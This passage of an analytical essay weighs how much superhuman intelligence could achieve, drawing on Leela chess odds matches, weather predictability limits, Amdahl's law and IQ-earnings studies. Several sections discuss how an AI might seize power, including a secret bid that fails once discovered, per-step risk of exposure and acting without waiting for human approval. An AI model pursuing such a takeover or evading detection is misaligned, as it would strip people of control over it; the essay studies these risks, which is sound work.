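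The table is also a fair test of Felten's argument. In the right-hand column, going from 100 to 800 positions adds about 150 Elo points, and going from 800 to 20,000 adds about 205, or between 44 and 50 points per doubling. This matches the pattern Felten noticed, in which exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in Elo. Even with these diminishing returns, the extra computing turned a program that lost most of its games without a queen into one that won four in five. In the middle column, the first increase adds 100 points, but the second subtracts about 80 because the program was modeling the wrong opponent.

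Kaufman, who helps to run the handicap programs, disputes that they only exploit human weakness. Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that the side with less material should avoid exchanges against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. The same reasoning, applied to the side that is ahead, gives titotal's method. Kaufman also reports that, when giving odds, these programs do far better than ordinary ones against bots trained on human games, and probably keep some of that advantage against conventional engines. So part of what Leela's developers added is skill at playing from behind, which ordinary chess programs rarely practise.

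### Strong players and slow games

The specialised programs have since played against many strong people, as well as a great many weak ones. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, reported in December 2025 that they had passed a million games online, and that a larger network had just added about 50 Elo points to the version that plays without a queen. The matches with known players, along with Navara's, look like this:

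| Date | Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Pace | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Fast | 3 out of 10 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast | 9.5 out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5 out of 8 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 8.5 out of 9 |
| 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
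| 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players, average game rating 2,166 | Classical | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

A player has a few minutes for a whole blitz game and an hour or more for a classical game. Two results from January 2025 show how much this difference matters. Caruana, then the second-highest-rated player in the world, scored half a point in nine blitz games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. In the same week Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2,473, beat Leela at the same handicap with an hour for each game and thirty seconds more for each move. Kaufman reported both results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin won the first two games by reaching blocked positions with symmetrical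 pawns, which VnExpress describes as an old weakness of chess programs. After the first day Leela's operators raised its search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and it scored one win and four draws in the last five games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the largest classical test. On 29 November 2025, people at a chess club in Israel played Leela for prize money, with ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It played at blitz speed on one home computer, with up to a dozen games at once. Its performance rating was 2,321, the rating at which a player would expect the same score against the same opponents in ordinary chess. In the five games that people won, their accuracy was at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and players with accuracies as high as 90 to 92 per cent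 lost. Leela usually made the position complicated and waited for a mistake.

In 59 blitz games without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top fifty, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, but its opponents had about 110 minutes for a forty-move game in Jerusalem and a little over four in blitz. This might suggest that 25 times as much thinking time is worth nearly 600 points to a person. Ordinary blitz and classical play are about 500 points apart, and the Leela Chess Zero project infers that handicaps widen the difference.

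I would not lean on that inference, and neither should anyone who looks at the fields.

The Jerusalem players were far weaker than the blitz opponents, most were aged 12 to 23 and probably underrated, and they could win money. Leela also does worse against weak opponents because its search is designed to assume the opponent is strong enough to score 50 per cent at the handicap. It therefore often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2,417, which leaves a gap of 492 points, about the usual size.

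Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the most recent large test, in which Leela played without its queen and its human opponents played without a knight. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over thirty blitz games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters failed. Xiong, who has been rated above 2,700 in blitz, won by 20 to 14 after a losing first day, and credited practice at full queen odds, where the person keeps every piece. A person still needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz at those odds.

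The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people overlook simple things at that speed. Whittington asked for games of thirty minutes or an hour instead. Kaufman replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games, but agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in them.

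### Why the two sets of games disagree

If Leela's rating in ordinary chess is about 3,600, playing without a queen lowers it by about 1,200 points in blitz, compared with the 2,800 that titotal found with Stockfish. Playing without a rook lowers it by about 700 in blitz and 1,300 in classical play, compared with titotal's 1,650. These estimates are crude, since programs and people rarely play each other in rated games, and Leela's handicap versions may be weaker than 3,600 at ordinary chess. Still, the difference is surprising because, by Kaufman's rule, a queen should be worth more to a near-master than to a casual player, and here it is worth less than half as much.

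The engine and the time limit explain part of the 1,600-point gap. titotal mentions no time limit for the person, whereas most of Leela's opponents had a few minutes. Suppose the specialised network is worth 280 points, Joshi's search another 150 (its reported gain against people online) and the time limit 600. Together they would account for 1,030 points, though the figures come from different handicaps and opponents, so the effects may not simply add. Some of the remainder may come from the difference between Stockfish and an ordinary Leela, or from luck, since titotal's queen result rests on ten games.

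The comparison does establish that H depends on much more than the missing piece. It changes by hundreds of points depending on the weaker side's skill and thinking time, and on the stronger side's model of its opponent. So even in one closed game with fixed rules, we can't tell how large a material disadvantage a side can overcome just from knowing how much more able it is.

People who expect large returns to intelligence can fairly claim that these results have shifted in their favor. titotal's games tested Stockfish without a queen, but Stockfish was the wrong program for playing with a handicap. Programmers had to tell Leela that its opponents make mistakes, whereas a generally intelligent agent would presumably notice this by itself and adapt. On this view, every handicap result is a lower bound on what skill can achieve, and that bound has risen quickly. Two years before Jerusalem,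 hardly anyone expected a program playing without a rook to beat grandmasters at blitz.

The results also support titotal's side. At odds of a queen for a knight, the person starts with a winning position, and a participant in Whittington's discussion pointed out that no program can win or even draw such a game unless the person makes a mistake. More intelligence helps the program only by making mistakes more likely, and the person can make fewer of them with more time, as Benjamin had, more practice, as Xiong had, or more care. The organisers also forbid players to consult a chess program, because a person who is a rook ahead and has Stockfish's help would almost certainly win. Nobody would enforce that rule in a real conflict, and titotal suggests that a weaker AI working with people might defeat a much cleverer one working against them.

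The two readings differ on which side could improve its position faster in a takeover. Leela's developers could train it in as many games as they wanted against an imitation of human play, and its opponents could try again the next day. An AI trying to seize power in a world with hidden information and shifting alliances might get neither practice games nor a second attempt, and the people opposing it might not get a second attempt either.

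## How the open world differs from a game

An agent in the open world lacks the practice games and second attempts that a chess program gets. It also has no list of possible moves, much of the situation is hidden from it, and the other players can team up or get an AI of their own. Any of these differences could make a lead in intelligence worth more or less than it is in chess.

### Unlisted options and scarce trials

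The rules of a closed game limit what intelligence can achieve. The chess engine Leela can make up for a missing rook with better moves, but it cannot bring in a piece from outside the game. In the open world, people who run short of something sometimes invent a way round the shortage. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German factories turned to nitrogen from the air to make explosives, using a process that the chemist Fritz Haber had demonstrated five years earlier. Players in a game cannot create options that the rules don't already allow, so the returns to intelligence should be higher in the open world than games suggest, possibly by a great deal.

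The differences between the open world and a game don't make the returns to intelligence unlimited. The forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that physical laws would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain us, so its inventions may look familiar. But there is a lot of room for invention within the known laws, as there was for Haber's process for making ammonia.

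The same process shows what pulls the other way. After Haber's demonstration, the chemical company BASF needed four years and thousands of catalyst tests before it could open a factory. A chess program can try out an idea in a fraction of a second and then put the pieces back. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), explain why this matters for reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI by rewarding good results. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching the reward is then

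$$(1-q)^H.$$

If q, the chance of failure at each step, is 5 per cent, the learner succeeds about once in 13 tries at a task of 50 steps, once in 170 tries at 100 steps, and once in 28,500 tries at 200 steps. AlphaZero could cope with odds like these because it could play as many games as it needed and return to any position to try something else. In a real negotiation, nobody can go back to an earlier point in the talks and try a different position.

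An AI can also learn from records of what people have tried. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that strong chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move and look it up, which gives them feedback without an opponent. An AI could use the vast record of human conversation on the internet in the same way, and fields such as mathematics and software security need little contact with the outside world. Records work well for learning about anything people have done often, but they are less useful for a superhuman agent's bid for power, since none of them show how people respond to one.

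It isn't clear that scarce trials reduce the advantage of being smarter. Suppose one learner needs 1,000 trials to master a task and another needs 10. If trials are unlimited, both master it and end up equally good at it. If only 20 are possible, only the second learner does. Scarcity makes everyone worse at the task, but it can widen the gap between a quick learner and a slow one. Sotala expects AI to learn more than people do from the same amount of data. Game programs like AlphaZero are poor evidence for that, because they got good through enormous amounts of practice.

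### Hidden information, luck and other players

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the better player's advantage shows up quickly. In contests that involve luck, it takes longer to appear. Suppose skill gives one side a 55 per cent chance of winning each round. That side does barely better than a coin toss in a single round, but it wins a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time. A trading firm can profit from its skill by making thousands of small bets, whereas a coup is usually a single round. Luck therefore lowers the returns to intelligence in one-off contests, but much less so where an agent can spread its effort over many attempts.

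It is harder to say whether hidden information raises or lowers the returns to intelligence. If nobody can find out a fact, it acts like luck. But if a clever agent can work the fact out from clues that others overlook, hiding it gives that agent an advantage it could not have in chess, where both players see the whole board. Sotala mentions that fairly crude statistics can already build accurate psychological profiles from people's Facebook likes, though few of those people expected their likes to reveal so much.

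The last difference is the number of players and the tools they have. A chess engine plays against one unaided person, but Barak and Edelman argue that people facing a takeover would have AI of their own. They distinguish long-term AI, which pursues its own strategy over years, from short-term AI, which produces things that people can judge on their merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They think the contest that matters is between long-term AI and people equipped with short-term AI. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have a large advantage. They add that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so people could use good ideas that they could never have come up with.

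Under the Elo formula, a side with a lead of 1,200 points has an expected score of 99.9 per cent. If tools raise the weaker side by 1,000 points, the lead falls to 200 and the expected score to 76 per cent. Access to tools therefore lowers the returns to superhuman intelligence if the defenders' tools are nearly as good as the attacker and do what their owners want. If people can trust only weak tools, most of the lead remains. Sotala also observes that narrow AI might help to detect a dangerous general AI, but that tools for profiling and manipulating people would probably exist by then too. Sotala does not say which effect is larger.

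Alliances can also help either side. Players who fear a leader can combine against it, which lowers the returns to being ahead. But unlike a chess player who is down a queen, an agent that starts with little can bargain by offering its services to one faction against another.

### Planning further ahead

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that better information-processing brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon grows. In any complicated situation, the further ahead we look, the more the outcome depends on things that nobody could know. Far enough ahead, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb that anyone can apply, such as "about average for the time of year".

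Being clever therefore gives little advantage on very easy questions, which simple rules already answer, or on very hard ones, which no method answers. Effort helps most on the questions in between, which for weather means forecasts days to weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also cite the fairly modest test scores of Swedish politicians and business leaders, but this kind of evidence has its own problems.

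The argument has the right form, but it leaves open how far ahead ability helps. If the limit in politics is two weeks, a superhuman strategist would gain little from its ability, but if it is thirty years, the limit would hardly hinder a takeover.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. One piece of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large contest in forecasting world events. Its best performers, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Sotala suspects that the superforecasters didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions.

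How predictable a field is also depends on who is predicting it. The 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. But the draft also quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who think that nobody can forecast large-scale history. Their example is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could all have been conceived as girls. That would have changed a great deal, and it is hard to see how extra intelligence would have helped anyone in 1870 predict the sex of three children who had not yet been conceived.

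### The arithmetic of chaos

For some physical systems, we can calculate the limit. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in our knowledge of the starting state, and λ the rate at which errors grow. After time t the error is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \delta e^{\lambda t}.$$

Let Δ be the size of error that makes a forecast useless. Setting ε(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the furthest useful forecast:

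$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days, so the precision needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

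The research group AI Impacts uses this to argue that some skills have low ceilings for any intelligence. Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes one of about 2.4 centimetres, as large as the disks. Someone who knew the ball's position a thousand times more precisely than that could predict only four more bounces.

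Intelligence mainly affects δ in the formula. An agent can reduce δ by building better instruments or by inferring more from the ones it has, and only the second can be done by thinking alone. It can change λ only by acting on the system or choosing to predict something else.

The formula also applies only to the best possible forecast, so it doesn't describe superforecasters and ordinary participants, who fall some way short of that. Under the formula, tripling the horizon from 100 days to 300 requires cubing the ratio Δ/δ. If an ordinary participant started with an error one tenth of the size that ruins a forecast, a superforecaster would have to start with an error one thousandth of that size. Nobody thinks that superforecasters know the present state of the world a hundred times more precisely than other keen amateurs. Much of the ordinary participants' error probably came from avoidable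 poor reasoning rather than from chaos.

In the real atmosphere, however, the formula may overstate the benefit of better measurements. Small disturbances, such as those inside a thunderstorm, grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, and each further halving added four-fifths as much as the last, infinitely many halvings would add only ten days. This is the strong form of the butterfly effect, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1969. It implies a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good their instruments are.

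In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated how far ahead such weather can be forecast. They ran the main European forecasting model repeatedly from almost identical starting points, with differences one tenth the size of the errors in the best current measurements. After 15 days the runs had little more in common than randomly chosen days from the same season. In one case, northern Europe had a cold surge, but one of the runs had slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States. Useful forecasts then reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tenfold better starting data would add up to five more days, compared with the 6.6 days it would add if forecast errors always doubled every two days.

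### What AI weather models add

AI weather models have since provided a new test of this question. They learn from about forty years of past weather to predict tomorrow's weather map from today's, without being given the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sceptics including Lorenz had long doubted that such an approach could work, and that one estimate held it would need 10³⁰ years of data. These models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures up to two weeks ahead, with a tiny fraction of the computation. That estimate was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming limits on what better thinking can get out of a given set of data.

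*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit more directly. Vonich and Hakim tested whether any plausible starting conditions would have led GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to the right forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by 77 per cent in the worst case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

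If the atmosphere lost all memory of its starting state after two weeks, no starting conditions should make a forecast accurate beyond that point. But the adjustments might also have worked by cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its largest gain came at four days, when its error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

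Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), gives more reason to doubt the 30-day result. They left the starting conditions alone and instead adjusted GraphCast for each date, using about 180,000 adjustable numbers alongside the model's 37 million. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. Since either adjustment can remove most of the error, a good fit doesn't show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, those changes alone improved GraphCast by 31 per cent rather than 79. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit in the atmosphere itself, because they can't tell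 how much of the improvement is genuine correction and how much is overfitting.

Even the original result wouldn't have shown that a cleverer forecaster could see a month ahead. The procedure chose each starting point using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster doesn't have. At best, the result shows that a good enough starting point exists. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether a forecaster could find it in time.

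The AI models' own behaviour can't settle where the limit lies either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models lack the strong butterfly effect, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. In a simplified system of equations, models trained on every detail behaved more like real physics, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern, giving useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moves forward a day at a time but only 2.0 days when it moves an hour at a time and has to follow faster changes.

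The coarse models probably do well because they learn how small processes affect large ones on average, without copying the errors that small processes produce. This partly supports people who expect large returns, since a model that ignores the right details can beat a more faithful simulation, and choosing those details is a form of intelligence. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) takes the idea further with a model that predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model does better than the leading physics-based system on several measures five to six weeks ahead, which is too far ahead for a useful forecast of a particular afternoon.

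So the two-week limit is less certain than it seemed in 2018, but nobody has a method that can forecast day-to-day weather beyond it. The failures of today's AI models at long range don't prove that the limit holds, because some of those failures come from faults in the software. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, some drifted, and some failed to follow the seasons.

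### Steering without a long forecast

The argument that chaos limits a takeover holds only if taking power requires long-range forecasts. People do many things successfully without them. A cyclist can't predict where the front wheel will be pointing in a minute, but stays upright by making small corrections several times a second.

The formula for error growth shows why this works. If an agent observes and corrects a system at intervals of length s, the error never grows beyond

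$$\delta e^{\lambda s},$$

provided that each correction brings it back down to δ. If errors double every two days and the agent corrects once a day, the error grows by about 41 per cent between corrections, whether the project lasts a week or a century. T has dropped out of the problem.

Sotala's reply to the horizon argument relies on this. Sotala argues that an AI could keep revising its plans faster and better than its opponents, even though a single plan that covers every possibility from the start is surely impossible. Leela already adapts in a similar way when it starts without a rook, since it can't foresee which mistake a grandmaster will make. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have ample room to outperform people, and gives chaos as one reason. A commenter in the forum thread *Superintelligence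 is not omniscience* answered that a capable AI would simply choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

To correct its course often, though, an agent needs fresh information and enough power to change events, and a weak agent may have little of either. It also has to survive its mistakes. A secret bid for power might fail the first time it is discovered, because an agent can't correct its course after someone has switched it off. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of getting through 100 steps unnoticed is about 37 per cent. More intelligence could reduce the risk at each step, but nobody knows by how much.

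Barak and Edelman could reasonably reply that if power comes from a long series of short corrections, each correction is the kind of task at which short-term AI excels, and the defenders have short-term AI too. The two sides would then differ mainly in how quickly they could act on good advice. People who insist on reading and approving each recommendation would be slower than an AI that doesn't wait for approval, but they may have far more resources. Sotala's point weakens the claim that a long horizon protects us, but it doesn't show that an AI would steer events better than a well-equipped opponent.

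### Waiting for the world

Even an agent that always knew its best next step would often have to wait for the results of the last one. Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, including experiments
- the need for data that nobody has collected yet
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, chaotic ones among them
- constraints from people, whose laws, habits and consent can hold things up
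- the laws of physics

The list mixes temporary shortages with permanent limits. Better instruments can supply missing data and a persuasive agent might win people's consent, but the speed of light is fixed. Amodei expects experiments to set a minimum time for many projects, because each experiment often has to build on the last, and extra laboratories can't shorten that sequence.

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of delay, called Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose thinking becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

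$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a five-year project consists of three years of thinking and two years of experiments, so p is 0.6. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the three years shrink to about a day. The project still takes two years and a day, which is only 2.5 times as fast as before, and infinitely fast thinking would save just one more day.

But this treats intelligence as speed alone. A better thinker might also choose more informative experiments, or replace some of them with calculation. If it needs only one kth as many, the formula becomes

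$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)/k + p/s}.$$

Halving the number of experiments brings the five-year project down to a year and a day, about 5 times faster than at the start. The two improvements also strengthen each other:

| | Same experiments | Half as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking 10 times faster | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 2.5 | 5.0 | 24.6 |

If the number of experiments stays the same, raising the speed of thought from 10 times to 1,000 times adds about 15 per cent to the overall gain. If only a tenth as many are needed, the same increase in speed more than doubles the gain. The argument about bottlenecks therefore depends mainly on k, the reduction in experiments that better thinking makes possible. A reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could be confident that there are no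 ways to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks Amodei discusses. The question is fair, but doubt that k must stay small is not evidence that it would be large.

Chess results can't be used to estimate k, because players do nothing but think between moves. In effect p is 1 and the formula reduces to S = s. Extrapolating from chess therefore overestimates the value of faster thinking for an agent that has to wait for cells to grow or committees to meet. The agent's opponents would have to wait too, but the agent could wait less than they did if it found a way to do without experiments they still needed.

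The interaction term I in the earlier table of settings and levels of ability is the correction to game results, and we know little about its size. Suppose, for illustration, that unlisted options multiply a superhuman agent's advantage by between 1 and 100, slow experiments by between 1/10 and 1, luck by between 1/2 and 1, and opponents with allies and AI tools by between 1/10 and 2. The combined multiplier could then be anywhere from 1/200 to 200. Even if we narrowed three of these ranges to single numbers, we could still be unsure whether games exaggerate or understate the returns to intelligence. The factors also aren't independent, because a new technology can provide faster experiments, better information or something to offer an ally.

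## What data on people, organisations and species can show

Unlike game results, data on people need no correction for the setting. The largest studies compare hundreds of thousands of men's scores on an army test taken in their teens with their pay in middle age, but these studies have problems measuring both intelligence and its returns.

### A scale made of ranks

An IQ score is a way of stating a rank. Test makers find the share p of people of the same age who do worse, look up where that share falls on a bell curve, and rescale the result so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15:

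$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts the share of people someone outscores into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of people is one standard deviation above the mean and gets an IQ score of 115, whether they answered two more questions correctly than average or twenty more.

The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. If the world's population doubled, the top score would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even if nobody had become better at thinking. Only about one person in 6 × 10³² would score 12 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander mentions an estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred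 standard deviations above average. Alexander puts that at an IQ of about 1,000 (at 15 points per standard deviation, it would be 1,600), but we can't work out from any such figure what such a person could do.

Ranks also depend on the comparison group. Terviö (2023) reports in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* that the average score of Finnish conscripts, on a nine-point scale, fell from 5.87 to 5.17 from one test year to the next, even though their raw results were still improving. The army had apparently redrawn the boundaries between scores.

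Because the unit is a convention, so is the slope of any curve we draw against it. Take four people whose achievements rise in a straight line with their standard scores, and put the same people on two other scales:

| Standard score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Percentile | 50 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 99.87 |
| Gain per percentile point | | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
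| A scale that doubles at each step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gain per unit of that scale | | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the same four people, returns to intelligence are constant on the standard scale, accelerate on the percentile scale and diminish on the doubling scale.

Item response models give psychologists a scale of ability that doesn't rely on ranks. They place people and test questions on one line, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, much as an Elo prediction depends on the gap between two players' ratings. With hard enough questions, the scale could extend past the ablest person. But its units can be stretched just as Elo points can. Testing an AI on this scale could establish that it is far ahead of everyone at solving problems, but we would have to find out separately what that lead is worth.

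### A plateau in Sweden

A flat stretch of the curve would stay flat on any of these scales. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, seem to have found one. They studied 59,387 Swedish-born men, comparing their scores on the army's compulsory test at 18 or 19 with their pay over eleven years around the age of 40. Average ability rises with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that it levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners score slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this because, in their theory, family background and early luck matter more than ability for reaching the very best jobs.

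It is tempting to conclude that intelligence beyond one standard deviation earns nothing. But the study asks how able high earners are, whereas the returns curve is about how much able people earn. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose ability decides who gets a good job, and a lottery then gives a tenth of the people in good jobs a very high salary:

| | Ordinary | Able | Brilliant |
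|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of a good job | 2% | 30% | 60% |
| People in good jobs | 180 | 270 | 60 |
| Very high salaries | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Chance of a very high salary | 0.2% | 3% | 6% |

The mix of abilities is the same among the very highly paid as among everyone in a good job, so a graph of ability against pay flattens at the top. Yet a brilliant person is twice as likely as an able one to get a very high salary, and thirty times as likely as an ordinary one. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a more general model by Denrell and Liu, in which early successes make later ones more likely. Although more skill helps everyone in the model, people of moderate skill are so much more common than people of extreme skill that the lucky ones among them dominate the top, and average skill there can even fall.

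The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis in which Lindqvist and colleagues grouped Swedish men by test score and compared their earnings. Earnings rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers and at similar rates among everyone else, with no plateau among the highest.

An average of one standard deviation is also not surprisingly low. If ability and earnings both followed bell curves, on suitable scales, and had a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 per cent of earners would average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability, even without a ceiling. Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* accepts that the average ability of high earners isn't the effect of ability on earnings. It fairly adds that if very high ability raised pay a great deal, top earners should have a higher average. The plateau is therefore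 some evidence against a large effect at the very top of Swedish pay.

The plateau in test scores among top earners may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö looked for it among 336,000 Finnish men, using an army test and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves of test scores against earnings look almost identical for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but above that the Finnish curve gets steeper. In the top percentile of Finnish earners, 29 per cent of the men had the highest of the nine possible scores. In Sweden, the equivalent share stops rising at the 90th percentile of pay and drops sharply after the 97th.

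Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the pattern was much the same in both countries. Top earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom percentile.

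Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö got the same curve with a much finer scale, so the coarse nine-point scale isn't the cause. Terviö speculates that rich Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, or that some future high earners may not have tried hard in the Swedish test, which men took before they knew whether they would serve in the military. Persistent Ruminator suggests that ability pays off later in a career, but that can't explain why the main results differ, because both come from men of the same age.

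### The top one in ten thousand

Studies of other outcomes have also failed to find a level beyond which ability stops helping. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) combined four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some of them from 1957. It fitted straight lines and curves to the relationship between ability in youth and later work, education, health and social life. The straight lines accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the curves accounted for an extra 0.1 per cent on average. Clearer Thinking compared people of low, average and high IQ in its own data and also found mostly small differences.

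This is good evidence against the popular idea that an IQ above 120 is useless or harmful, but it has little bearing on whether there is a ceiling higher up. The bending curve in the earlier example can never pass 22, yet with the same noise as before, allowing for its bend would add only about 0.01 per cent to the variation explained among ordinary people. That is a tenth of what Brown and colleagues found and rightly called insignificant, so a curve with a hard ceiling can still pass their test as a straight line.

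To see what happens higher up, we need a test that separates very able people from one another. The top score on a nine-point army scale covers roughly the best 4 per cent, so someone who is one in 25 gets the same score as someone who is one in a million. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, avoids this by giving the SAT, a university entrance test for 17-year-olds, to children of 12 or 13. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a review of the results by the study's directors, says that the top 1 per cent of people span more than a third of the whole range of ability.

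They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in that top 1 per cent, into quarters by score and followed up more than 25 years later. In the highest quarter 13.2 per cent had a patent, against 4.8 per cent in the lowest. RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, reports that the odds of a doctorate were 3.56 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds of an income in the national top 5 per cent were 2.31 times as high. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 participants with others who held the same level of degree. Patents and scientific papers still became more common as childhood scores rose.

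The study's most extreme group scored in the top one in 10,000, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed up 320 members of this group after ten years and found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Later figures show that 44 per cent of the group had a doctorate, 15 per cent had a patent and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was one of the children in the wider study, quotes results for its older and less selective groups in the blog post *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). In those groups, which were surveyed at a later age, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

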